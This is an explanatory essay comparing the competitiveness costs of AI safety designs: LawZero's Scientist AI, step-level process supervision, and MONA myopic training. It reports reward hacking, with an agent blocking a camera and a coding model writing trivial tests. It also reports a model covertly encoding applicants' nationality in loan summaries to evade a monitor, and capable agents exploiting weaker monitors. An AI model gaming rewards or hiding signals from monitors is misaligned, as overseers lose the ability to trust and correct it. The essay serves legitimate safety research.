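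The number of withheld answers may also rise with use. Many releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can add up to an unacceptable total, so Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among them. If the budget were divided equally, a system that gave a million answers could allow each one only a thousandth of the risk allowed by a system that gave a thousand. Deducting only the risk each answer adds would be less wasteful, since most answers have no bearing on the harm in question. The scheme also assumes that silence is safe, which may not be true in a medical emergency, for example. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where silence carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

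### What Bengio's estimates rest on

Bengio's estimates differ according to how a developer would use the design.

| Version | Cost, by Bengio's account | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained from scratch | Within LawZero's means | In principle, but the model would be too small to compete |
| Large existing model, fine-tuned | Much less than training from scratch | No |
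| Guardrail beside an ordinary agent | Roughly double the computing, perhaps less | Only to a predictor trained from scratch, never to the agent it checks |
| Full-scale model trained from scratch | Billions of dollars | To the predictor, but not yet to an agent built on it |

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the cost of training Scientist AI should not be "really significantly different" from that of current training for a model of the same size, because it would use the same kinds of network, raw data and basic method of adjusting the weights. Only the training objective and the presentation of the data would change, so LawZero could also adopt most improvements that other developers make.

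The paper supports this by arguing that a good enough predictor would contain at least as much information as a language model. For any unfinished text, one could ask the predictor how probable each possible next word is, and the answers would reproduce a language model's predictions. This doesn't show that the same amount of computing would produce a predictor that good. The cost estimate depends on current training methods being able to do so, which the paper says plainly it has not tested.

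Bengio also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model trained with the same data and computing power, which would make the alignment tax negative. One reason is that its reasoning consists of separate statements whose probabilities must be consistent with each other, whereas a chain of thought can contain plausible nonsense that happens to score well. The second is that a model that has learned causes should cope better when circumstances change, because the laws of physics stay the same even when the data look different. Bengio cites research on causal learning for the second reason, but no one has yet tested either by comparing Scientist AI with a language model.

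*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Accuracy here means closeness to the Bayesian posterior, and the claim is that training which brings the predictor closer to the posterior also makes coordinated deception harder. This doesn't show that the predictor would be competitive, because it could become more accurate in this sense and still be worse than the baseline at everything customers pay for. The paper treats competitive performance as a separate matter that depends on further assumptions.

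Wiblin also doubted the claim of greater capability because he thought AI companies would already be investing in the design if it were true. Bengio answered that the companies had not seen the mathematics, which LawZero published only in July, and that fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to the existing method. Both explanations are plausible, and the companies' inaction is weak evidence either way.

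The estimate that a guardrail would double the computing needed came from Wiblin, who assumed that a company would train an ordinary agent and then an equally capable Scientist AI to check it. Bengio called this "roughly right", but also said that a guardrail might need less computing because it specialises in predicting harm. Using less could be risky, because a capable agent may find loopholes in a less capable monitor, as Bengio warned in the same interview.

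Here too, the added cost depends on what monitoring a company already has. A company with no monitor would pay the full cost of the second model. If a company already runs a full-size language model to check its agent's actions, replacing that model with Scientist AI might hardly change its running costs. Its training costs could still double if it now uses one model as both agent and monitor, as Wiblin said Anthropic did with its Mythos model.

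Bengio estimated that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy. (The Logic mentions a reported US$30 million at the start and a later grant from the Gates Foundation.) In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, or very roughly US$200 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office, dedicated computing in Canada and a larger research team. If "billions" means only two billion US dollars, LawZero now has about an eighth of that, and it must also pay its staff from the same money.

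A full-scale ordinary model also costs billions, so for a company about to train one anyway, the alignment tax would be only the difference in cost between the two training runs, plus the risk that the new method fails. LawZero has no such run to redirect, so the full cost of training Scientist AI is new spending.

### How LawZero plans to test the claims

LawZero plans two kinds of matched comparison. In one, it would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch on the new objective. It would then compare each model's honesty and capability with those of an existing open model of the same size trained on the same data. This is the more direct test of the performance tax, but the models would be far smaller than the leading ones.

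In the other comparison, LawZero would take a larger pretrained model, preferably one trained without reinforcement learning, and fine-tune it on the new objective and data. The researchers would test the model repeatedly during fine-tuning, hoping to see deception fall steadily without a loss of capability. This would show how much more honest the model becomes with each additional amount of fine-tuning, but it could not test the guarantee, which requires training to start from random weights.

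The researchers have already run into a problem with the second comparison. Bengio said that most open models score lower on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A model's score might therefore drop after Scientist AI training for this reason alone. To control for this, researchers could fine-tune a second copy of the model by the same amount on ordinary text and compare the two versions. If the original model scored 70, the copy with ordinary fine-tuning 64 and the Scientist AI version 62, the tax would be two points, rather than the eight suggested by a comparison with the original. Test questions that no developer had seen would also help.

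No results from either comparison were known as of early December 2026. The July paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Objections to the design

Some forecasts change the events they describe, and a predictor that ignored its own influence would get these wrong. If a trusted system announces that a bank has a 10% chance of failing, customers may stay calm and the true chance may be 10%. If it announces 80%, they may withdraw their money and make 80% correct. Bengio and colleagues reply that the design does take such effects into account. For each possible announcement q, the predictor estimates the probability of the event on the assumption that the system has announced q. The scaffold then looks for a value that remains correct once announced:

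q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

The "do" marks an action the system takes rather than a fact it observes. In the bank example, both 10% and 80% satisfy the equation. The scaffold would choose between them using written rules that outsiders can audit, such as preferring the less harmful one.

Sometimes no forecast can stay accurate once people react to it. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, the true chance might be 10% when they avoid it and 90% otherwise. The best possible forecast is then 50%, which is 40 points below the true chance of 90%. Any system that published a single number would face the same difficulty, so this is not part of the alignment tax. The design does require extra computing to search for a consistent answer, and it delays learning from its influence until the next training run.

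Wiblin also raised the old worry that a system that never experiments will fall behind one that learns by acting. Bengio answered that making the best prediction from existing data is a separate task from deciding which data to collect next. A good predictor can help with the second task by estimating how much an experiment would reveal. If two theories of a disease are equally likely, an experiment can decide between them when they predict opposite results but is worthless when they predict the same one. An agent built on the predictor could run the informative experiments, and the guardrail could block the dangerous ones.

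That answer depends on the agent version, which LawZero is still developing and which the published guarantee does not cover. For practical skills such as navigating a website, Bengio would train the predictor on records of what agents did and what happened next. The records could come from any agent, so Scientist AI would not need trial and error of its own, but someone would have to produce them. If they came mainly from agents that other companies had trained by reinforcement learning, LawZero would probably lag behind those companies, and its predictor would have little evidence for judging an action that no agent had tried.

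As with Karnofsky's tools, the predictor would be easy to turn into an agent by adding a program that carries out whichever action the predictor rates most likely to succeed. Bengio accepts this and intends to do it, because customers want agents. The danger is that a program searching hard for successful actions will find the ones whose harm the guardrail underestimates. Bengio proposes using the same network to choose actions and to judge their harm, and training it so that the search avoids areas where the harm estimates are unreliable. The system would also reject an action when its estimate of the harm was too uncertain.

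Being easy to convert into an agent makes the design more competitive but less safe. A Scientist AI that could act might do the same work as the agents now on sale, but it would need the harm estimates at every step, and the existing theorem would cover only the predictor inside it. Bengio acknowledged in the interview that someone could remove the guardrail, which the theorem would not prevent, and he therefore considers technical safety insufficient without political agreements.

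The design may arrive too late. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the full agent version might take "more years than months". If AI improves suddenly, a delay that long could rule the design out however well it performed. Bengio therefore plans to release something useful early and strengthen it later. The first release would be a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model. It would lack the guarantee, but companies could add it to their present systems. If it prevented some accidents, it would also gain time for the rest of the programme.

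Wiblin explained why many safety researchers prefer to work on existing systems. If the chance of disaster is 50% and straightforward repairs could reduce it to 10%, those repairs would be worth four times as much as a perfect design that removed the remaining 10%. Bengio did not dispute the arithmetic, but said that both kinds of work can go on together and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable. His reply is a good argument for funding LawZero's experiments, which cost little by the industry's standards, but a weaker one for a leading company to stake its next model on the design before the results are in.

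Early customers might accept a less capable system if it were more reliable. Wiblin suggested banks and the military, where a single bad action can be disastrous, and Bengio agreed that the first versions would probably go to such users. Wiblin thought a company that was losing the current AI race might risk training the full-scale model, since it has less to lose from a failed training run than the leaders do. Bengio found that plausible but would rather see a coalition of governments pay for the model.

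## Does grading each step of reasoning cost more than grading the answer?

Process-based supervision departs much less from current practice than Scientist AI does. The developer still trains a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, but gives feedback on each step of the reasoning, either in addition to feedback on the final answer or instead of it. Several groups have compared it directly with outcome-based supervision, so estimates of its effect on competitiveness rely less on argument than those for the designs above.

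### A wrong step and a right answer

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example from a model that learned only from final answers. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use every two days? The model reasoned in two steps:

1. Three outings with two masks each make 6 masks a day.
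2. There are "2 days in a day", so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks.

The answer is right, but the second step is nonsense. A program that compares the answer with an answer key would give this solution full marks, while a person grading each step would accept the first step and reject the second.

A reward model can do either kind of grading when people are too slow or a problem has no answer key. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is right. A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is right, and multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. If a process reward model rated the two steps above at 0.98 and 0.10 (invented figures), the solution would score 0.098, whereas an outcome reward model might give it 0.95. A developer can use either model to choose the best of several finished answers or to supply the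 reward in reinforcement learning.

Uesato and colleagues give two reasons to think step grading is safer. First, it favours reasoning that people can follow, whereas grading only the answer may favour any strategy that scores well, even one people can't understand. Second, it removes an incentive to tamper with the feedback. For example, an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could score higher by nudging them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, an action's score doesn't increase when that action later changes their preferences. Step grading doesn't guarantee that the written steps match the model's internal computation, which is a separate problem for any design that relies on readable reasoning.

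### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested versions of a model with 70 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Some versions learned only from final answers, apart from five worked examples in the prompt. Others learned to imitate full solutions written by people, which the researchers counted as a process-based method. Each version wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one. People then checked the reasoning in a sample of solutions with right answers.

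| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Accuracy was only one or two points lower with training on answers alone, but far more of the right answers had bad reasoning behind them. The figures for reasoning are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if it counted when either one did.

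Final answers also took much less work to supply than full solutions, since an answer is one to four tokens (words or parts of words) and a full solution is hundreds. The process reward model also needed people to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. These labels added little, as can be seen in the last two rows of the table, because the outcome reward model had largely learned to grade steps without them. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77%. The researchers suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and warned that this might not hold outside mathematics.

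OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), using far more labels and harder problems from a collection called MATH. It trained the reward models from GPT-4 and paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A separate model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model picked the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4% and a majority vote for 69.6%.

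The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a matched experiment, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers to train smaller graders on identical solutions. The graders trained on step labels still performed clearly better. Lightman and colleagues think DeepMind found little difference because it had few step labels. In their own data, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and adding more step labels gave better results.

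They concluded that process-based supervision has a negative alignment tax, since the method they considered safer also performed better. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, qualifies this with "at least in the math domain". The claim also covers only performance, not the development tax. The team collected 1,085,590 labels before discarding some. If each took 30 seconds and labellers cost $50 an hour (both invented figures), the total would be about 9,000 hours and $450,000. A company that could afford GPT-4 could afford that, but the answer key used to grade final answers was free.

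A comment on LessWrong's post about the announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, made the more serious objection that the experiments measured capability and the case for safety was only an analogy. Lightman and colleagues never used their grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result doesn't show whether a model trained that way would reason honestly or learn to fool the grader.

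### Why DeepSeek graded only the answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model could improve by having its answers graded, without grading its reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and, as a smaller formatting requirement, reasoning placed between the correct markers. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems and ran tests on code.

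For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, each right answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. Training then makes every step in the right answers more likely, including any nonsense steps, and every step in the wrong answers less likely.

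R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the 500 problems that OpenAI had used as a test, it scored 95.9% with a single attempt, while OpenAI's best method scored 78.2% by choosing from 1,860 attempts at each problem. The underlying models differed, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the supervision. But R1-Zero's developer got excellent results without any step labels.

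DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is right, because labels from models may be poor and people can't label enough. The third reason was that a learned grader leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to close the loopholes takes more compute and complicates the training process. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was small compared with the extra compute they needed. It added that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

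The last objection applies to any learned grader, so DeepSeek also avoided outcome reward models for reasoning tasks. It did use learned graders to train the final R1 model on open-ended requests, which no program can check, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use risked reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has since become standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as common in mathematics, coding, games and simulation, and as cheap wherever a checker exists. OpenAI has not published its training method for o1 and o3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a belief that these models also learned from process reward models, but this is an inference from the company's earlier research.

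### Cheaper step labels

Researchers have also tried to replace the human labellers. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model finish each partial solution eight times and compared the resulting answers with the correct one. If any matched, the latest step counted as good. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

This replaces labour with computing. To label a ten-step solution, the model has to continue from each of the first nine steps eight times. One continuation from each step takes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 new steps, so all eight take 360. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that a search that repeatedly halves the solution can find the first mistake with fewer continuations. In this example, it would need to test about four positions instead of nine.

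The labels were good enough to improve training. Step rewards raised the score of Mistral-7B, a small model, on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewards from an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%. Both graders were learned models, and the comparison doesn't include DeepSeek's later method, which checks answers directly.

But sampled continuations can miss the errors that step grading is supposed to catch. In the mask problem, a model continuing after "2 days in a day" would almost certainly answer 12, so the nonsense step would count as good. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba measured the effect on graders in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained graders on three kinds of labels and tested how well each found the first mistake in a solution. The score, F1, is high only if a grader both catches mistakes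 and accepts correct solutions.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Finding mistakes (F1) | Right answers when picking one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A larger model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (OpenAI's labels) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The grader trained on human labels was the best of the three at grading steps, with less than a third as much training data as the others, but it was the worst at picking right answers. A developer who tested only for right answers would therefore prefer the labels that produced the worst grader at finding mistakes. None of the three graders beat a simple majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time.

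Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions where the continuations and the judge agreed on the location of the first mistake, about 40% of the total. Their final process reward models, trained on a larger set filtered the same way, beat the majority vote. The larger one picked right answers about as often as an outcome reward model of the same size (69.3% against 68.9%), but it was much better at finding mistakes, with an F1 of 78.3 against 38.9.

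A capable reasoning model may need no special training to grade steps. In the same tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 when simply asked to judge them. Training on outcome labels can also teach a model to grade steps, as DeepMind's experiment had suggested. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained to judge whole solutions could also become better at judging steps, with much less supervision. This depended on the starting model, since one that had already learned to check its reasoning kept improving at both, while another got better at judging answers but later got worse at judging steps. As reasoning models improve, the cost of labeling steps is becoming the cost of having a model read the solution.

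### Does step feedback need fewer examples?

A step label carries more information than an outcome label, so it should teach a model faster. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the advantage is limited under certain conditions. Their method resembles working out the prices in a shop from receipts that show only the totals. One receipt reveals little, but the prices become clear once the same items have appeared in enough different baskets. In the same way, a program can search for the step rewards r that best match the total reward R of each solution:

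minimise Σ (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H − R)²

If the data cover the situations that a good solution would meet, grading only the answer requires more example solutions than grading each step, but only by some fixed power of H, the number of steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, narrowed the difference to one extra factor of H. If that factor applies to the number of solutions, a twenty-step task needs about twenty times as many solutions when only the answers are graded. But each solution then needs one label instead of twenty, so the total number of labels would be about the same.

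The receipts method works because the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step. But a single wrong step can make a proof fail, and a failed proof gets the same grade whether it contains one mistake or ten. Ren and Xie proved that when all H steps must succeed, learning from a fixed set of outcomes may take on the order of 2^H solutions, or about a million for twenty steps.

Early steps are a particular problem. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models reasoning as a production line where only the finished item gets an inspection, and each stage blurs the evidence of what happened before it. The number of stages over which a fault can still be traced is roughly

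ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

where n is the number of items inspected, Δ² the strength of the original signal and η the share of it that survives each stage. With 10,000 items, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, the limit is about 47 stages. By this formula, inspecting ten times as many items would extend it only to about 61, whereas one inspection in the middle of the line starts the count again. Emadi's result doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, because the coverage they assume fails in this model.

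DeepSeek's success is compatible with these limits, because its model could already solve some of the problems after pretraining. If every problem is equally hard and a model is right 15.6% of the time, only about 7% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, 98% of groups contain none, and those groups provide no information about which answers were better. DeepSeek's own attempts with smaller models produced no meaningful gains.

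Step scores can provide feedback when every answer in a group is wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds them to the answer check for this reason. It also includes a correction, because process reward models can give high scores to fluent but wrong solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) also combines the two, treating the answer check as more reliable and the step scores as more detailed. Both methods still reward the outcome, which matters for safety as well as capability.

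### Good step grades are not the same as ignoring outcomes

People in this debate often conflate whether the grader judges steps well with whether outcomes still influence the training. A good grader would reject the nonsense about two days in a day. The argument about tampering instead requires that an action's later results add nothing to its reward.

Most supposedly process-based methods use outcomes somewhere. *Math-Shepherd* derives every step label from them. OpenAI's labellers judged each step directly, but they could see the right answer, and the researchers mostly chose solutions with wrong answers for them to label. DeepMind built its process reward model from its outcome reward model and chose among successive versions of its trained models by the accuracy of their final answers.

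Many recent methods explicitly reward a correct final answer as well as correct steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tested rewards that combine the share of correct steps with the correctness of the answer, giving the steps 90%, 50% or 10% of the weight. With equal weights, the nonsensical mask solution would earn 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, while a solution with the same first step that then miscalculated 6 × 2 as 14 would earn only 0.25. Even with 90% of the weight on steps, the mask solution would earn more, 0.55 compared with 0.45.

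Even without the answer check, an agent could still gain by influencing its grader if training adds up the step scores, because an early action then gets credit for any high scores it makes possible later. DeepMind avoided this in one version by treating each step as a separate task. MONA, a method for training agents without credit for later outcomes, takes this idea further.

According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), step rewards sacrifice no performance exactly when the actions with the highest total step reward are always among those with the best expected outcome. One way to meet this condition is to reward each step for the progress it makes on a fixed scale, so that the rewards between a given start and finish always add up to the same amount. Such rewards can speed up training without reducing performance. But if tampering produces the best measured outcome, it remains the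 best strategy, so these rewards provide none of the protection that Uesato and colleagues described.

### Where step grading costs more, less or the same

Grading each step costs more than grading the answer when a program can check the answer and the model already succeeds fairly often. Checking the answer then costs almost nothing, whereas a process reward model requires labels and more computing, and adds a new target for reward hacking. These conditions hold for much of the mathematics and programming on which developers now train reasoning models. A process reward model may still be worth the expense for choosing among finished answers.

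Grading each step takes about as much work as grading the answer when no answer key exists. Lightman and colleagues pointed out that a person judging such a solution has to look for its first mistake anyway, so recording where it occurs adds little work. In research mathematics, the proof is itself the answer being graded. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses a model to divide a proof into single deductions and mark each as verified, flawed or open. The model may mark a step as flawed only if it can point to a definite error.

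Step grading is also used in fields where a right answer is not enough. *FaithMed* (2026) grades the steps of medical reasoning against written criteria, including whether they are faithful to the evidence. *PRO-Step* (2026) grades the reasoning behind answers based on retrieved documents, checking whether each step is logical and whether the text supports it. Checking only the answer would cost less in both cases, but it would not test whether a doctor or researcher could rely on the reasoning.

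Grading each step could cost less than grading the answer on long problems that a model almost never solves, because finding each right answer would take so many attempts. The evidence for this is mainly theoretical. Step grading may also be cheap where software can check the steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) specifies what kind of input and output each operation allows, so a program can check every step without labels or a learned grader. However, an operation can pass this check and still be the wrong one to use.

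Steps are hardest to grade when the model is an agent. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that there is often no clear way to call a single action correct, so researchers estimate its quality from what eventually happened. The developer then pays for step grading but still trains on outcomes. Judging the actions on their merits takes expertise. In chip design, for example, a program can measure a finished layout's area and power use, but only an expert could say whether each placement was sensible.

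Even if step grades were free and perfect, using them could lower performance outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding good steps also improves the results. But Uesato and colleagues warned that manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction. An assistant that earned no reward for manipulation could therefore score lower on satisfaction than one that did.

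## What does it cost to train an agent without credit for later outcomes?

A myopic objective removes an agent's incentive to set up high scores later, but it also removes the foresight the agent would normally learn in training. In the best-known version, an overseer (a person or a trusted model) supplies that foresight by judging how useful each action looks. The agent's competitiveness depends largely on how good those judgements are.

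Paul Christiano proposed agents of this kind in 2014 and called them approval-directed, because they take the action that an overseer would approve of most. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) and tested it at Google DeepMind. The usual training of chatbots on human feedback is already close to MONA, since people rate one response at a time. The loss of competitiveness is therefore mainly in agents whose work takes many steps.

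### Two ways to credit an action

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the reward it earns immediately and for a discounted sum of all later rewards:

credit for action i = r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r_T

Here r_i is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. Training favours an action that earns nothing now but leads to a large reward ten steps later, whether or not anyone understands why the action works.

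MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval, A_i:

credit for action i = r_i + A_i

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without looking at what the action eventually led to, which rules out labels derived from final answers, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*.

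Without the approval term, the loss in performance has no upper limit. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves this with a choice between two actions. The first looks slightly better but leads to no reward, while the second leads to a reward of M one step later. An agent that takes whatever looks best now gets 0 instead of M, and M can be arbitrarily large. An overseer who knew about M would remove this loss by approving of the second action.

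Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can produce the best possible agent if the overseer's estimates are perfect. They also prove that the agent will do at least as well as an imperfect expert if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert could expect to earn by taking over after it. Suppose a chess coach would choose a move that gives them a 60% chance of winning but, when shown a different move, correctly judges that it would give them a 70% chance. An agent trained on the coach's judgements would play the better move. Both results require accurate estimates for every possible action, which no real overseer can provide.

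### The camera example

The simplest of the paper's three experiments uses a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for every other step. It can earn more by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first.

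Suppose the intended plan takes 6 steps and the trick takes 15 (invented figures), and γ is 1. The total rewards are:

- intended plan: 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95
- blocking the camera: 2 − 13 × 0.01 = 1.87

Ordinary training gives the push towards the camera credit for both boxes, so the agent learns the trick. Under MONA, that push and a push towards the hole both earn −0.01, so the approval determines which gets more credit. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that does the task as intended. Blocking the camera only makes the job longer for that policy, so the approval might be 0.96 for the position after the push towards the hole and 0.91 for the position after the push towards the camera. The push towards the hole then gets more credit, 0.95 against 0.90, and the agent learns the intended plan.

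MONA does not deal with a hack that takes only one step. If the camera were already blocked and one box were in the hole, the agent would immediately earn a reward of 1 for pushing in a second box, and only strong disapproval from the overseer could outweigh that reward.

### Observed reward and the reward designers wanted

The other two experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Both training methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

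In the programming experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to solve it. A second model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's score was the share of these ten tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them but did badly on a separate, better set of tests.

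In the loan experiment, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

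With ordinary training, the model exceeded this limit by learning to signal nationality covertly through the tone of its summaries. For example, its summary for a Welsh teacher was favourable about her finances, while its summary for an otherwise identical English teacher stressed how little income she had left. The monitor rarely flagged this. The team later found the same hidden signals after accidentally rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and suspected that earlier safety training had made it less likely to do so openly.

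| Experiment | What ordinary training taught | Observed reward | What the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | To write trivial tests | Higher with ordinary training | Better programs with MONA |
| Loans | To signal nationality through tone | Above 0.4 with ordinary training, about 0.4 with MONA | Decisions independent of nationality only with MONA |
| Camera | To block the camera | Higher with ordinary training | Intended plan in 99.9% of episodes with MONA, 7.7% with ordinary training |

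The camera percentages come from data that DeepMind released and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined. MONA has a performance tax in all three experiments if performance means the observed reward, but a negative alignment tax (a gain) if it means what the designers wanted.

The experiments favour MONA because the researchers chose tasks in which cheating is rewarded. They also told the programming model to be a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved the problems too well for training to improve it. In early versions of that experiment, the model rarely tried to cheat, and both methods produced honest behaviour. On tasks where the model rarely tries to cheat, MONA would reduce competitiveness without improving safety.

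Ordinary training does better than MONA when the observed reward is correct and the overseer misses something useful. If the tone of the loan summaries had conveyed a legitimate fact whose value the overseer didn't recognise, MONA would still have given the model no credit for including it. The agent could have decided 70% of cases correctly rather than 100%.

Go is the clearest case because its rules define winning exactly. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have great difficulty producing such a move, because a human overseer would not have approved of it.

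### What happens when the overseer makes mistakes

The overseer in the main camera experiment was perfect. When the researchers added random errors to its approvals, the agent needed credit for more of its own future rewards to do the task well. With a suitable intermediate amount of credit, the agent still performed well without hacking, even when the errors were large. But a very inaccurate overseer led to more hacking than no overseer.

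Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, made up of two simple classifiers trained on 512 examples. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it carried out the intended plan in only 11.9% of episodes and failed at the task in the rest. Under the perfect overseer, it carried out the intended plan in 99.9% of episodes.

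This suggests that MONA depends on a good overseer, because the agent gets nearly all its guidance about the future from the overseer's approvals. If the approvals barely distinguish useful moves from useless ones, the agent learns little, whereas an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can still learn from the final result. A company using MONA would therefore have to spend more on a good overseer, which adds to the development tax.

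The test was too small to measure how much performance an agent loses when it is trained without credit for later outcomes. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, while the result for the perfect overseer came from about a million, roughly 650 times as many. An agent with so little training might have failed under a perfect overseer too. It also had little chance to learn the hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Most settings had only one run, and Heath didn't repeat the programming or loan experiments. Training agents for a million steps under each kind of overseer would show how much of the gap comes from the overseer.

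### What later credit is worth to practical agents

Developers of commercial agents have also varied how much credit their agents get for later outcomes, aiming to improve performance. They did not add an overseer's approval to make up for the missing credit, so their results are a better guide to the performance lost through myopia alone than through MONA.

Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *UI-S1*, where they trained a model to operate phone apps and websites. They got their worst results when they set γ to 0, which removes all credit for later rewards, and their best at 0.5. The reward at each step measured agreement with an expert's recorded action, so an equally good alternative earned less. An overseer who could recognise good alternatives might have reduced the loss in performance from setting γ to 0.

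In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), a sales agent converted 24.44% of customers when trained on whole conversations and 21.64% when trained on single turns, or about 11% fewer sales. The agent trained on single turns also scored lower on compliance, with 60.09 against 66.72.

A mild discount can also reduce performance. With γ = 0.95, the first action of a 6-turn task gets 77% of the final reward as credit, while the first action of a 20-turn task gets only 38%. Training then favours short attempts even at tasks that need long ones. *ProCredit* (2026) found that raising γ from 0.95 to 1 improved task completion by about 3 points for a model with 4 billion weights, 10 points for one with 9 billion and 13 points for one with 35 billion. If that pattern continued in larger models, myopia would reduce performance most in the most capable agents. But the study covers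 only one method at three sizes, and does not include a test with later credit removed altogether.

Rewards for single steps can also improve performance when people or programs can easily judge unfinished work. *Teaching an Agent to Sketch One Part at a Time* (2026) found that an agent drew better when the reward at each step depended on the drawing so far than when every step got the same reward, based on the finished picture. Half-finished negotiations and software projects are harder to judge than a half-finished sketch, which shows fairly well how the whole will turn out.

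### Is the protection worth its price?

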